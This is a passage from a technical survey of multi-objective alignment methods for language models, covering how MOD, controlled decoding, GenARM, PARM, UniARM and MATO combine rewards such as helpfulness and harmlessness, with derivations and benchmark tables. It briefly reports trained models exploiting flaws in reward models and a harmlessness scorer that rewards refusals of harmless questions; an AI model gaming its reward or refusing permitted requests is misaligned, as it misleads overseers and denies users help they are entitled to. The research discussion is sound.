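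The humour model's mean of 0.66 is more surprising, since it beats both ways of combining the models. At each of the ten settings, one of the three objective-specific models, used alone, has a higher weighted sum than either MOD or averaging. This is consistent with the theory, because MOD approximates the policy with the best reward minus KL penalty, and a model trained hard on one objective can get a higher reward by moving further from the reference model. Whether that explains the gap is unknown, because Shi and colleagues did not measure the KL divergence. Their version of MOD always takes the most probable token, so it has no sampling distribution to compare with the reference model, and they published example responses instead. The combinations were clearly more balanced, since all three of their rewards are positive, whereas each model on its own has at least one negative reward.

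Further tests used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, MOD generally did better than parameter averaging under four penalties. MODPO, a retraining method that works only with the KL penalty, did slightly better than MOD. In another test, Shi and colleagues stopped training early to test how well MOD works with models that are far from optimal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, combined the three models at equal weights, and averaged the scores for five qualities of the responses.

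| Penalty used in training | MOD | Parameter averaging | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 59.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 59.4 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 51.7 | 56.9 |

MOD beat parameter averaging in every row but beat the best single model in only two.

Parameter averaging failed completely with negative preference weights, which MOD can handle. With weights of 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, the averaged model answered the question about arson by repeating the word "Start". Such weights push the parameters far beyond those of any trained model, where the logits no longer respond linearly to changes in them.

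### Combining three Tülu models

MOD can also combine models of different sizes, which parameter averaging cannot do. Shi and colleagues used three public Tülu 2 models: a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for coding and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other on general feedback about response quality. They tested the combinations on BBH (varied reasoning problems), GSM (school mathematics), ToxiGen (toxic output, where lower is better) and Codex (programming problems solved at the first attempt).

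| Weights: coding / safety / feedback | Codex | GSM | BBH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Feedback model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57 / 0.10 / 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the combination improved on that model in all four tests. Reasoning rose by 7.9%, coding by 8.3% and mathematics by 33.3%, and toxic output fell from 5 to 0.58. The combination scored higher in reasoning and coding than any of the three models alone, but both 13-billion-parameter models scored higher than the combination in mathematics.

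Equal weights gave the best reasoning score of the three settings and almost no toxic output, but they cut the coding score from 41.68 to 21.95, below the scores of both models without special training in code. One possible cause is the factor F that token-by-token decoding leaves out. Two models may be partway through different correct programs, and code that switches between them will often not run. The feedback model seems to account for much of the loss, since equal weights on the coding and safety models alone gave 36.59.

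A developer tunes these weights against benchmarks, so they don't reflect a user's values the way weights on helpfulness and harmlessness do. Shi and colleagues tried only three settings of the weights with all three models. The derivation of MOD doesn't cover this case, because the models did not share a reference model and the coding model learned by imitating examples, without a reward or a KL penalty. The gains are an empirical finding about combining language models, much like those Chan and colleagues found on tasks with right and wrong answers.

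### MOD as a baseline in later papers

Later papers have used MOD as a baseline, with less favourable results. Son and colleagues trained one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, starting from Google's Gemma-2-2B, and combined them at six weight settings, using MOD and parameter averaging. Both methods had lower worst-case rewards, meaning the reward for whichever objective does worst, than controlled decoding with equal weights. Controlled decoding keeps Gemma unchanged, generates several candidates for each short block of text, and continues with the one that separate scorers rate highest.

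MOD was at a disadvantage in this test because it doesn't try to raise the lowest reward and it used less computation. Controlled decoding chose among 16 candidates per block and took 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as plain generation, whereas combining two models takes roughly twice the computation of running one. The training may also have mattered. Son and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. A model they retrained this way on the equally weighted rewards reached a KL divergence of 336 from the reference model, compared with at most about 28 for controlled decoding. If the objective-specific models moved similarly far, they were probably not close to the optimal policies that MOD assumes.

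Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, tested MOD on helpfulness and humour with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. They cite the decoding-time realignment paper for the method, but they describe weighted decoding from several single-objective models, which fits MOD. As the weights changed in steps of 0.2, MOD traced a smooth and evenly spread front, so users could control the balance. However, both MOD and retraining generally earned lower rewards than training-free methods that describe the objectives in the prompt. Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data differed too much from the test prompts, and they show cases where trained models exploited flaws in the reward models.

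Progress in the underlying models may also explain part of this. Lee and colleagues found that stating the weights in the prompt barely changed the responses of a Llama-2-7B model that was not trained to follow them. Qwen3-8B follows such descriptions much better, so prompting is now a stronger baseline for methods that require extra training than it was in 2024. However, the results of the prompt-based methods were unevenly spread as the weights changed, which made these methods harder to control than MOD.

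Lee and colleagues discuss MOD only in their overview of existing approaches and did not test it in their experiments. They object that MOD assembles the intermediate trade-offs by a fixed rule and never optimises them in training. MAESTRO, their single model that follows weights stated in the prompt, beat rewarded soups in most comparisons. This doesn't show how MAESTRO compares with MOD, which also mostly beat parameter averaging in 2024.

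These studies don't establish how good the product rule is, because they start from different base models, train them with different algorithms and judge them by different measures. Some use the same reward models, but that doesn't make the scores reliable. Shi and colleagues, Son and colleagues and Lee and colleagues all used the same small harmlessness scorer, which Lee and colleagues found rewards refusals of harmless questions. A low score for MOD could come from the rule itself, from poorly trained objective-specific models, or from a base model that needed little extra training. To separate these causes, researchers would have to combine one set of models in several ways, retrain the same base model at each weight setting, and compare all the results at equal KL divergence.

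### The cost of running several models

MOD runs every objective-specific model for each token. Luo and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per token for MOD with two models and 0.05 for a single retrained model. At those speeds, a 200-token answer would take 24 seconds instead of 10. Running the models in parallel on separate processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Parameter averaging avoids the extra computation because it merges the models into one.

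Memory use is easier to reduce than computation. Low-rank adapters leave a model's original parameters unchanged and add a small trainable correction to each large matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 64, the size Lee and colleagues used, is stored as about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. A developer can keep one copy of the base model and a separate adapter for each objective, as Shi and colleagues suggest. Each objective still needs its own pass through the network, because the adapters change the intermediate results from the first layers onwards. Adapters help only when the models share a base, which the three Tülu models did not.

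Published training times vary widely. Luo and colleagues report 131 hours for MOD and 144 for retraining. MOD needed two models and retraining needed six, one for each weight setting. If all the runs were equally long, MOD would take about a third of the time, so the two totals probably cover runs of different lengths. Lee and colleagues report times closer to the ratio of runs, with two objective-specific models taking a little under a fifth of the time needed for retraining at eleven settings. MOD could use the same two models as rewarded soups, so its training would take the same time.

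By those figures, training two objective-specific models takes about as long as retraining for two weight settings. With two objectives, MOD therefore saves training time once users need a third setting, but it requires a second pass for every token it generates. Retraining would be better for a service with two or three fixed settings and heavy traffic, while MOD uses less compute when there are many settings and little traffic.

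## Steering one frozen model with a separate scorer for each objective

MOD and retraining both require fine-tuning the language model, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large. A developer can instead keep one language model frozen, meaning unchanged, and train a scorer for each objective. The scorers can be much smaller than the language model. As the frozen model generates text, they rate its possible continuations, and the weighted sum of their ratings shifts the choice towards higher-rated ones.

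The main difficulty is that an ordinary reward model rates finished responses, but each token must be chosen before the response is finished. Some researchers have solved this by training value functions, which predict the final reward from unfinished text, and others by training reward models that split the reward into a separate amount for each token.

### Value functions

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses value functions. The value V_i of an unfinished text is the average reward r_i it would earn if the reference model wrote the rest. In the hunting example, suppose that after "Sure" the reference model gives the plain list 80% of the time and the list with advice 20% of the time. The plain list scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and the list with advice scores 7 for both, so "Sure" has a helpfulness value of 8.6 and a harmlessness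 value of 3.0.

The probability of each possible next token s is then

π(s | text so far) is proportional to π_ref(s | text so far) · exp( λ Σ_i w_i V_i(text so far, s) ).

This is the formula for the best policy, with values replacing rewards and single tokens replacing whole responses. The weighted sum is exact, as it is for Q in the step-level method for diffusion models, because a value is also an average over what one fixed model would write.

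However, the steered model, not the reference model, will write the rest of the response. Suppose that after token *a* the reference model earns a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and that after *b* it always earns 5. Both tokens have a value of 5, so the formula doesn't favour either. But a model that is also steered at the next token would almost always reach the reward of 10 after *a*. If the reference model gives both tokens the same probability and β = 2, the best policy for whole responses starts with *a* 86% of the time, while the value-based rule does so only 50% of the time. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the usual one.

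To train a value function, developers let the reference model write many responses and have the reward model score each finished one. The scorer then learns to predict that final score from every unfinished version of the response, by minimising

½ Σ_t ( V_i(x, first t tokens of y) − r_i(x,y) )².

Predicting the average reward gives the lowest squared error, so if the same opening leads equally often to final rewards of 2 and 8, the scorer does best by predicting 5. Mudgal and colleagues call this version CD-FUDGE, after FUDGE, a 2021 method it builds on. They also propose CD-Q, which trains the scorer's prediction for a partial response to match the average of its predictions one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Only the prediction for a finished response has to match the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from responses that other models wrote, and its predictions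 of response length were much less noisy than those of CD-FUDGE.

Both kinds of scorer were less accurate than the reward model they learned from. On 1,500 test pairs of finished responses, the reward model matched the human preference 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for CD-FUDGE and 63.1% for CD-Q.

Rating every possible next token can also be slow, because a scorer that outputs a single number has to run once for each token, and a vocabulary may hold 32,000. The scorer in *Merge and Guide* (2025) avoids this by outputting values for all possible next tokens in one pass. MAVIS, which Carleton and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduces the computation by using a small value model for each objective.

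### Choosing among blocks of text

Mudgal and colleagues also use value functions to choose among longer pieces of text. The frozen model writes K continuations, called blocks, of B tokens each. The scorers rate every block, and the software keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of scores. It then repeats the process from the extended text until it keeps a block that ends the response.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the frozen model writes three candidate blocks. The last three columns of the table show the weighted sums, with the helpfulness weight listed first.

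| Candidate block | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "Spray the entrance after dark" | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 2: "Put on thick clothing, then" | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3: "Keep away and call an expert" | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

Equal weights select block 2, a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness selects block 1, and a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness selects block 3. The weights can stay fixed for the whole response, or an algorithm can recompute them for each block, as Son and colleagues do with worst-case weights.

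With fixed weights, λ doesn't affect this choice, because multiplying all three sums by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. Sampling a block with probability proportional to exp(λ × weighted sum) would instead give probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21% at equal weights and λ = 1. In block-wise selection, K and B determine how far the output moves from the reference model. The frozen model writes every candidate, so it might have produced the winning block unaided.

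If a block is as long as the whole response, the method becomes best-of-K sampling, in which the frozen model writes K complete responses and the software returns the one with the highest reward. This requires no value function, since the reward models can score finished responses directly. The KL divergence of best-of-K from the reference model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, and with shorter blocks this bound applies to each block. Choosing the best of 50 complete responses gives a bound of 2.93. Choosing the best of 6 in each of three blocks gives almost the same total bound, 2.88, but the model writes only as much text as six complete responses. Less text is needed because three choices among six blocks can lead to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different responses.

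Mudgal and colleagues found a saving of this size when they used response length as the reward. With CD-Q and K = 6, block-wise selection reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Block-wise selection can also show the user the first block as soon as it is chosen, while best-of-K has to finish every response before showing any text.

For a combined reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, the token-by-token rule improved little on the training methods in the comparison. Block-wise selection did much better but didn't match best-of-K. Larger blocks gave better results, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested. This is plausible because a scorer has more text to judge at the end of a long block than after one extra token.

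Rating blocks instead of single tokens also reduces the number of ratings. With two objectives and 16 candidates at every token, a 160-token response requires 5,120 ratings, but blocks of 16 tokens reduce this to 320. The frozen model still generates 16 times as much text as it returns.

Mudgal and colleagues combined the scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for length. Used alone, the first scorer made responses longer. Adding the length scorer with a negative weight kept them at their original length, but they then won fewer comparisons against the unsteered model. Changing the weights required no training. The scorers also worked with language models they had not been trained for. When Mudgal and colleagues replaced the frozen model with a larger one from the same family, block-wise selection still performed about as well as best-of-K.

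### Token-level reward models

Several earlier methods used ordinary reward models to choose single tokens. One of them, ARGS, applies the reward model directly to unfinished text, for which it was not trained. Another, Transfer-Q, first extends the text after each candidate token and then scores the result, which takes far longer. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a reward model that gives each token its own reward. It has the same form as a language model, and the reward of a response is its log-probability under this model:

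r(x,y) = log π_r(y_1 | x) + log π_r(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log π_r(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1)).

One pass of π_r gives the rewards of all possible next tokens, just as one pass of a language model gives all their probabilities.

Xu and colleagues train π_r on the usual pairs of responses. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, using the same loss function as an ordinary reward model. With several objectives, they train one such model for each. At every token, the frozen model and all the reward models run once, and the next token comes from

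π_ref(s | text so far) · Π_i π_r,i(s | text so far)^(w_i/β),

scaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Requiring a reward to be a log-probability may seem restrictive, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. But Xu and colleagues prove that it excludes no policy. Any reward r can be replaced with

log( exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_z exp(r(x,z)) ),

where z runs over all possible responses. This is a log-probability, and it differs from r only by an amount that is the same for every response to a prompt, so the best policy stays the same. The proof concerns whole responses, however. Sampling from the product one token at a time introduces the same error as in MOD, since it ignores how well the models will agree on the rest of the text.

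Xu and colleagues compared the methods on 300 prompts, using LLaMA-7B as the frozen model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4 as the judge. GenARM won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%. It won 48% and lost 45% against a model fine-tuned with DPO, roughly matching it. Generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS and 130.5 with Transfer-Q.

With separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM reached a better Pareto front than parameter averaging and did about as well as retraining for each weight setting. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from token-level reward models but combines them through a game between the objectives instead of a fixed weighted sum.

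### One scorer for all weights

GenARM has to run one reward model per objective at every token. A second problem, according to Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) in *PARM*, is that each model learns only from its own objective, so the rewards may conflict when added together. *Merge and Guide* reports a similar difficulty with value functions. Adding the predictions of several value models gave relatively poor control over the balance between objectives, and merging the models' parameters into one value model worked better.

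PARM replaces the separate reward models with a single one that takes the weights as an input. It uses a low-rank adapter, but Lin and colleagues place a small square matrix between the adapter's two thin matrices, and part of it depends on the weights:

θ(w) = θ_0 + s · B · W(w) · A.

Here θ_0 is an original matrix of the model, A and B are the thin matrices and s is a constant. In the experiments, W is an 8-by-8 matrix. One 4-by-4 part is the same for all preference weights, another 4-by-4 part is computed from them, and the remaining entries are zero, so the preference weights affect each large matrix through only 16 numbers. Each training step draws random preference weights, computes the loss for each objective and updates the adapter to reduce the weighted sum of these losses. At generation time, only the frozen model and this one reward model run.

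UniARM, by Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), changes how the weights enter the reward model. In PARM, the weight-dependent part of the adapter processes the text separately from the shared part. Xie and colleagues argue that this mixes up what the objectives have in common with what is specific to each. In UniARM, one shared adapter processes the text, and the weights only rescale and shift its output. If h is the list of numbers that a layer produces with the shared adapter, UniARM replaces it with

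(1 + γ) · h + η,

multiplying entry by entry. A small network computes γ and η from the weights and short descriptions of the objectives. Xie and colleagues also add a second training loss, which compares responses by their weighted total reward instead of one objective at a time.

Both papers tested their methods on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B at eleven weight settings. They measured hypervolume and average weighted reward, which is the weighted sum of the rewards, averaged over all settings. The table shows their reported results.

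| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, Xie and colleagues | Weighted reward, Lin and colleagues | Weighted reward, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 69.8 | 68.5 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 88.7 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 97.7 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 109.0 | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | 129.2 | – | 3.58 |

The ranking by hypervolume is the same in both papers. GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD but a lower average weighted reward, so its best results cover more of the reward space, but it less often gives users a good result at the weights they asked for. The size of the gap in average weighted reward is uncertain because GenARM's figure more than doubles from one paper to the other. Lin and colleagues report that PARM improves the average weighted reward by 224% over GenARM, but the improvement is only 54% when calculated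 from Xie and colleagues' figures. The papers used different limits on response length, which may explain part of the difference.

UniARM improves on PARM by 18.5% in hypervolume and 30.2% in average weighted reward. Without the second loss, hypervolume is 123.5, so the new adapter accounts for almost three quarters of the hypervolume gain. Reward models supply the labels for the second loss and also score the final responses, so some of the remaining gain may reflect a closer fit to those scorers. With three objectives and a 13-billion-parameter frozen model, the improvements over PARM are smaller, at 5.4% in hypervolume and 10.7% in average weighted reward.

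Using a single scorer saves more time when the scorers are large compared with the frozen model. Lin and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter model for three objectives with scorers of 1.1 billion parameters. PARM, with one scorer, took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, while GenARM, with three, took 48. These times are roughly proportional to the parameters each method runs per token, 8.1 billion for PARM and 10.3 billion for GenARM. When Xie and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter scorers with the 13-billion-parameter model, PARM and UniARM both took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 18.6 for GenARM.

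### How a small scorer can steer a larger model

A scorer only has to rate continuations that are already likely under the frozen model, and the frozen model supplies the fluency and factual knowledge. A token to which the frozen model assigns very low probability usually stays unlikely after the scorer's adjustment. Judging whether a continuation is rude or dangerous may also require a less capable model than writing a good answer to a difficult question.

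Xu and colleagues tested this with Tülu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer all three and compared the results with versions of the same models fine-tuned with DPO. Steering did better than fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters and almost as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved a little over 70% of the improvement that fine-tuning gave.

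The approach also works with several objectives. Lin and colleagues steered Alpaca-65B with scorers trained from Alpaca-7B. PARM reached a hypervolume of 121.7, compared with 114.8 for GenARM and 96.6 for a version of MOD that steers the large model with small DPO models. UniARM later reached 131.8 in a similar test. None of these papers compared the steered 65B model with one fine-tuned for the same objectives, because fine-tuning at that size was too expensive. The results can be used to rank the steering methods, but they don't show how much performance a developer loses by not fine-tuning.

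For two objectives, ordinary MOD would run two 65-billion-parameter models at every token, 130 billion parameters in total. GenARM runs 79 billion and PARM 72 billion. Token-level scorers need the same vocabulary as the frozen model, because the software adds their ratings token by token. A scorer that rates blocks can read them as ordinary text, so it can work with any language model.

### How scorers relate to multiplied models

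MOD is itself a way of steering one model with token-level rewards. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the reward recovered from an objective-specific model and its reference model splits into a separate amount for each token s:

q_i(s) = β log( π_i(s | text so far) / π_ref(s | text so far) ).

Using these token rewards to steer the reference model gives

π_ref(s) · exp( (1/β) Σ_i w_i q_i(s) ) = π_ref(s) · Π_i ( π_i(s) / π_ref(s) )^(w_i) = Π_i π_i(s)^(w_i),

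where all probabilities depend on the text so far. The last step holds because the weights add up to one. The result is exactly the MOD rule, before scaling. Researchers often call a reward or value obtained from such a ratio implicit, because nobody trained a separate model to output it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, combine both kinds, using implicit values to choose tokens and explicit ones to choose longer chunks.

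The ratios can also steer a different, larger model, as in proxy-tuning. The larger model's probabilities then replace the first π_ref, but the small reference model must still run because it remains in the ratios. With two objectives, generating each token requires running one large model and three small ones. GenARM needs only two small models alongside the large one because it trains each π_r to supply the reward without dividing by a reference model.

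The token rewards in MOD differ from value functions in what they assume about the rest of the response. If π_i is the best policy for its objective, q_i(s) is the amount by which adding s changes

U_i = β log( average of exp(r_i/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing the text ).

High rewards count for more in U_i than in an ordinary average. In the earlier example, tokens *a* and *b* both have a value of 5, but U_i is 8.6 after *a* and 5 after *b*, because a steered model can pursue the reward of 10. But each U_i is calculated as if the model were steered towards objective i alone, so MOD overrates tokens that suit each objective separately but not both together. Value functions avoid this error because they add exactly across objectives, but they don't account for later steering.

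## Setting the weights from the user, the prompt or the text so far

A user or developer can fix the preference weights before the model receives a prompt. An algorithm can also compute them from the user's earlier choices, the prompt, or the text generated so far. Each source carries more information about the response in progress than the one before it, but gives the user less direct control.

### Weights chosen in advance

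The weights set how much a point on one objective counts relative to a point on another. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, one point of helpfulness counts as much as four points of harmlessness. Few users know what a point on either scale looks like in practice, so most would have to try several settings and compare the answers.

A developer can also search for good weights on a validation set of sample prompts. The developer generates responses at each candidate setting, rates them, and keeps the setting with the best average. Shi and colleagues did this on a small scale, trying three settings for their Tülu models. Three objectives with weights in steps of one tenth give 66 settings, so trying them all on 500 prompts would require 33,000 responses. The search also needs a separate measure of overall quality, such as human ratings, because the weighted sum can't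 show which weights are right.

The result depends on how closely the validation prompts resemble those of real users. Suppose a setting that favours helpfulness gets an average rating of 8 on ordinary prompts and 2 on dangerous ones, while a setting that favours harmlessness gets 6 and 9. If 5% of the validation prompts are dangerous, the helpful setting averages 7.70 and the harmless one 6.15. If 40% of real prompts are dangerous, the helpful setting averages only 5.6 and the harmless one 7.2. The harmless setting becomes the better choice when the share of dangerous prompts passes about 22%. A system that used the helpful setting for ordinary prompts and the harmless one for dangerous prompts would average 8.4 on the real prompts, more than either fixed setting.

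### Weights inferred from earlier choices

A user's past choices between pairs of responses can help estimate that user's weights. In the hunting example, the list with advice has the highest weighted sum only when the helpfulness weight is between 0.25 and about 0.71, so a user who prefers it to both the plain list and the refusal should have a weight in that range.

Real choices are less consistent, so a developer can fit the weights with the formula used to train reward models:

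probability of choosing y_1 over y_2 = σ( Σ_i v_i ( r_i(x,y_1) − r_i(x,y_2) ) ).

The reward models stay fixed, and the developer fits only the non-negative numbers v_i, one per objective. Dividing each v_i by their sum gives the preference weights. Fitting a few numbers takes far fewer choices between responses than training a reward model. But pairs in which one response scores higher on every objective do little to determine the weights, because all weights predict the same choice. The weights may also not suit new topics, since someone who likes blunt comments on their code may want more careful answers about their health.

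### Weights predicted from the prompt

Preference Orchestrator, the system of Liu and colleagues, predicts a separate set of weights for each prompt. Its training data are ordinary preference pairs, of which it uses only the preferred responses. Each reward model scores the preferred response y, and the scores become target weights through a softmax:

w_i = exp( r_i(x,y)/τ ) / Σ_j exp( r_j(x,y)/τ ).

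A small text model, XLM-RoBERTa-base, then learns to predict these targets from the prompt alone. Liu and colleagues reason that annotators preferred the response because it balanced the objectives well for that prompt, so its scores should show which objectives mattered. They set τ to 0.1, which makes the targets sensitive to small differences in the scores. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and a gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring objective a weight above 0.99.

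However, a high score on an objective doesn't show that the objective mattered. A recipe will score high on harmlessness because recipes are rarely dangerous. Comparing the preferred response with the rejected one would be more informative. The targets also depend on arbitrary features of the reward models. Adding 0.1 to every score from one model doesn't change how that model ranks responses, but it multiplies the odds in favour of its objective by 2.7.

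Liu and colleagues tested the predicted weights in training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on four rewards, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4o then judged the responses on three general benchmarks.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 34.0% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
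| One overall reward | 39.5% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| Four rewards, equal weights | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Four rewards, predicted weights | 47.3% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

Predicted weights beat equal weights by 19 points on Arena-Hard, but equal weights were a weak baseline that did worse than simply imitating examples. Predicted weights beat training on one overall reward by 8 points and the best other method in the paper by 1.5. Liu and colleagues did not compare the predictor with the best fixed weights, so some of the gain might come from better weights on average rather than from varying them by prompt. Using the predictor's average weights for every prompt would test this.

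They also used the predictor to choose preference weights for training a model that takes such weights in its prompt. At equal weights, this model scored higher than one trained with a similar method that draws training weights at random on harmlessness (0.47 against 0.03) and humour (1.03 against 0.65), but slightly lower on helpfulness (1.28 against 1.31).

The paper's theorem on the superiority of adaptive weights doesn't show that they are better. It assumes that every prompt has a correct set of weights and measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for those weights. For fixed weights, it proves that the shortfall is at least some positive amount. For predicted weights, the proven minimum shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. Because both results are lower bounds, they don't show which shortfall is larger. That would require an upper bound on the shortfall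 for predicted weights.

Liu and colleagues did not combine their predictor with MOD, but the theory allows it. The product rule is derived separately for each prompt, so the weights can differ between prompts as long as they stay the same throughout a response.

### Prompts as stand-ins for trained models

Methods that adjust weights during generation need a running measure of how well the text meets each objective. They can get one without training anything by comparing a model's predictions under different prompts. A capable model told to be concise behaves somewhat like one fine-tuned for conciseness, so it can replace an objective-specific model.

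*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts per objective, an expert prompt that encourages the wanted quality and an adversarial prompt that encourages its opposite. To create them, the method samples several responses to a query and scores them with a reward model. It gives the language model the best responses as examples for generating still better ones, and the worst as examples for generating still worse ones. After a few rounds, a stronger model such as GPT-4 is given the most extreme responses and writes an instruction that would produce each kind. The method needs reward models to create the prompts, but not to generate text.

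During generation, each objective favours tokens that are more likely under its expert prompt than under its adversarial prompt. The user sets the weights, and the score of a token s is

Σ_i w_i · π(s | expert prompt i) / π(s | adversarial prompt i).

Tokens that are very unlikely under the expert prompt are excluded. The formula averages the ratios, whereas MOD would multiply them. Suppose one token has ratios of 10 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and another has a ratio of 2 for both. At equal weights, averaging gives 5.05 and 2, so the first token scores higher. Multiplying gives √(10 × 0.1) = 1 and √(2 × 2) = 2, so the more balanced second token scores higher.

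When Fu and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B towards one objective at a time on Anthropic's dialogue data, helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 1.03 and harmlessness from −0.17 to −0.03. Models already trained with PPO gained less: helpfulness rose from 2.68 to 2.86 and harmlessness from 2.77 to 2.80. Changing the weights between objectives produced a range of trade-offs from a single model. With the smaller model Phi-2, the trade-offs were worse when they removed the adversarial prompts or replaced the constructed prompts with a single keyword such as "helpful".

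Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, apply a similar comparison to complete responses or long segments. The model generates several candidates, and the software ranks them by

log π(y|x) + c · log( π(y|x,p) / π(y|x) ),

where p is a stated preference and c sets its strength. (The full formula can also discount later tokens.) At c = 1, this is the ordinary log-probability with the preference in the prompt, and a larger c gives the preference more influence. With only one preference, there are no weights to balance.

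### Adjusting the weights as the text grows

MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses prompts both to steer the text and to set the weights. The user describes each objective in words and may state initial weights. After each token, MATO computes how much more likely the text so far is with the prompt for objective k, written c_k, than without it:

R_k = Σ_t log( π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens, c_k) / π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ).

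A generated token adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the friendliness sum if the prompt "be friendly" doubles its probability, and subtracts the same amount if the prompt halves it. The sum is the implicit reward from the previous section, with a prompted model in place of a trained one. Luo and colleagues also multiply the sum by β, which has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by β in the formulas below.

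An objective with a low sum has had little influence on the text, so MATO increases its weight. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_k w_k R_k + τ · KL( w ‖ w^init ).

The first term is smallest when all the weight is on the objective with the lowest sum. The second term is a charge for moving away from the user's initial weights, and τ sets its strength. To find the minimum, define

w_k\* = w_k^init · exp(−R_k/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ_j w_j^init · exp(−R_j/τ).

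Taking logarithms gives R_k = τ log( w_k^init / w_k\* ) − τ log Z. Substituting this for R_k cancels the initial weights and leaves

Σ_k w_k R_k + τ · KL( w ‖ w^init ) = τ · KL( w ‖ w\* ) − τ log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on w, and it is zero when w = w\*. The proof is the same as the one for the best policy, with the initial weights in place of the reference model and −R_k in place of the reward. Son and colleagues compute worst-case weights without this kind of anchor.

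Suppose the initial weights are equal and the sums are 3 and 1. The new weights are (0.12, 0.88) at τ = 1 and (0.38, 0.62) at τ = 4. If the user had asked for 0.8 and 0.2, the weights at τ = 1 would be (0.35, 0.65), so the objective the user cared about more would have the smaller weight. An initial weight of zero stays at zero.

Preference Orchestrator gives more weight to objectives on which a good response scores high, because it treats a high score as a sign of importance. MATO instead treats low-scoring objectives as neglected and gives them more weight.

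### What happens in long responses

The sums can grow with the length of the text, but only the differences between them affect the weights. The weights stay moderate in a long response if two sums grow at the same rate, but become extreme if one consistently grows faster than the other. At τ = 1 and with equal initial weights, a lead of 0.02 per token gives the leading objective a weight of 0.12 and the other a weight of 0.88 after 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, the leading objective's weight is below 0.0001.

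The adjustment normally limits such a lead, because it favours tokens that suit the objective that is behind. But some prompts barely change what the model writes. A model that rarely makes spelling mistakes, for example, will write almost the same text whether or not the prompt asks for correct spelling. The sum for spelling then stays near zero while the others grow, so spelling ends up with most of the weight even though the model already spells well. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not be comparable across objectives. Even with perfectly trained models in place of prompts, log-ratios would recover each reward only up to a constant. This constant makes no difference when the weights are fixed, but it can affect the weights in MATO, which compares the sums directly.

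The adjustment can also weaken the effect of the user's initial weights. Suppose two sums grow equally fast when their current weights are equal. If the user asks for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first sum initially grows faster, and its weight falls. The weights become equal once the first sum leads by τ log 4, or about 1.4 at τ = 1. Both sums then grow at the same rate, so the user's preference produces a fixed lead instead of a lasting difference in emphasis.

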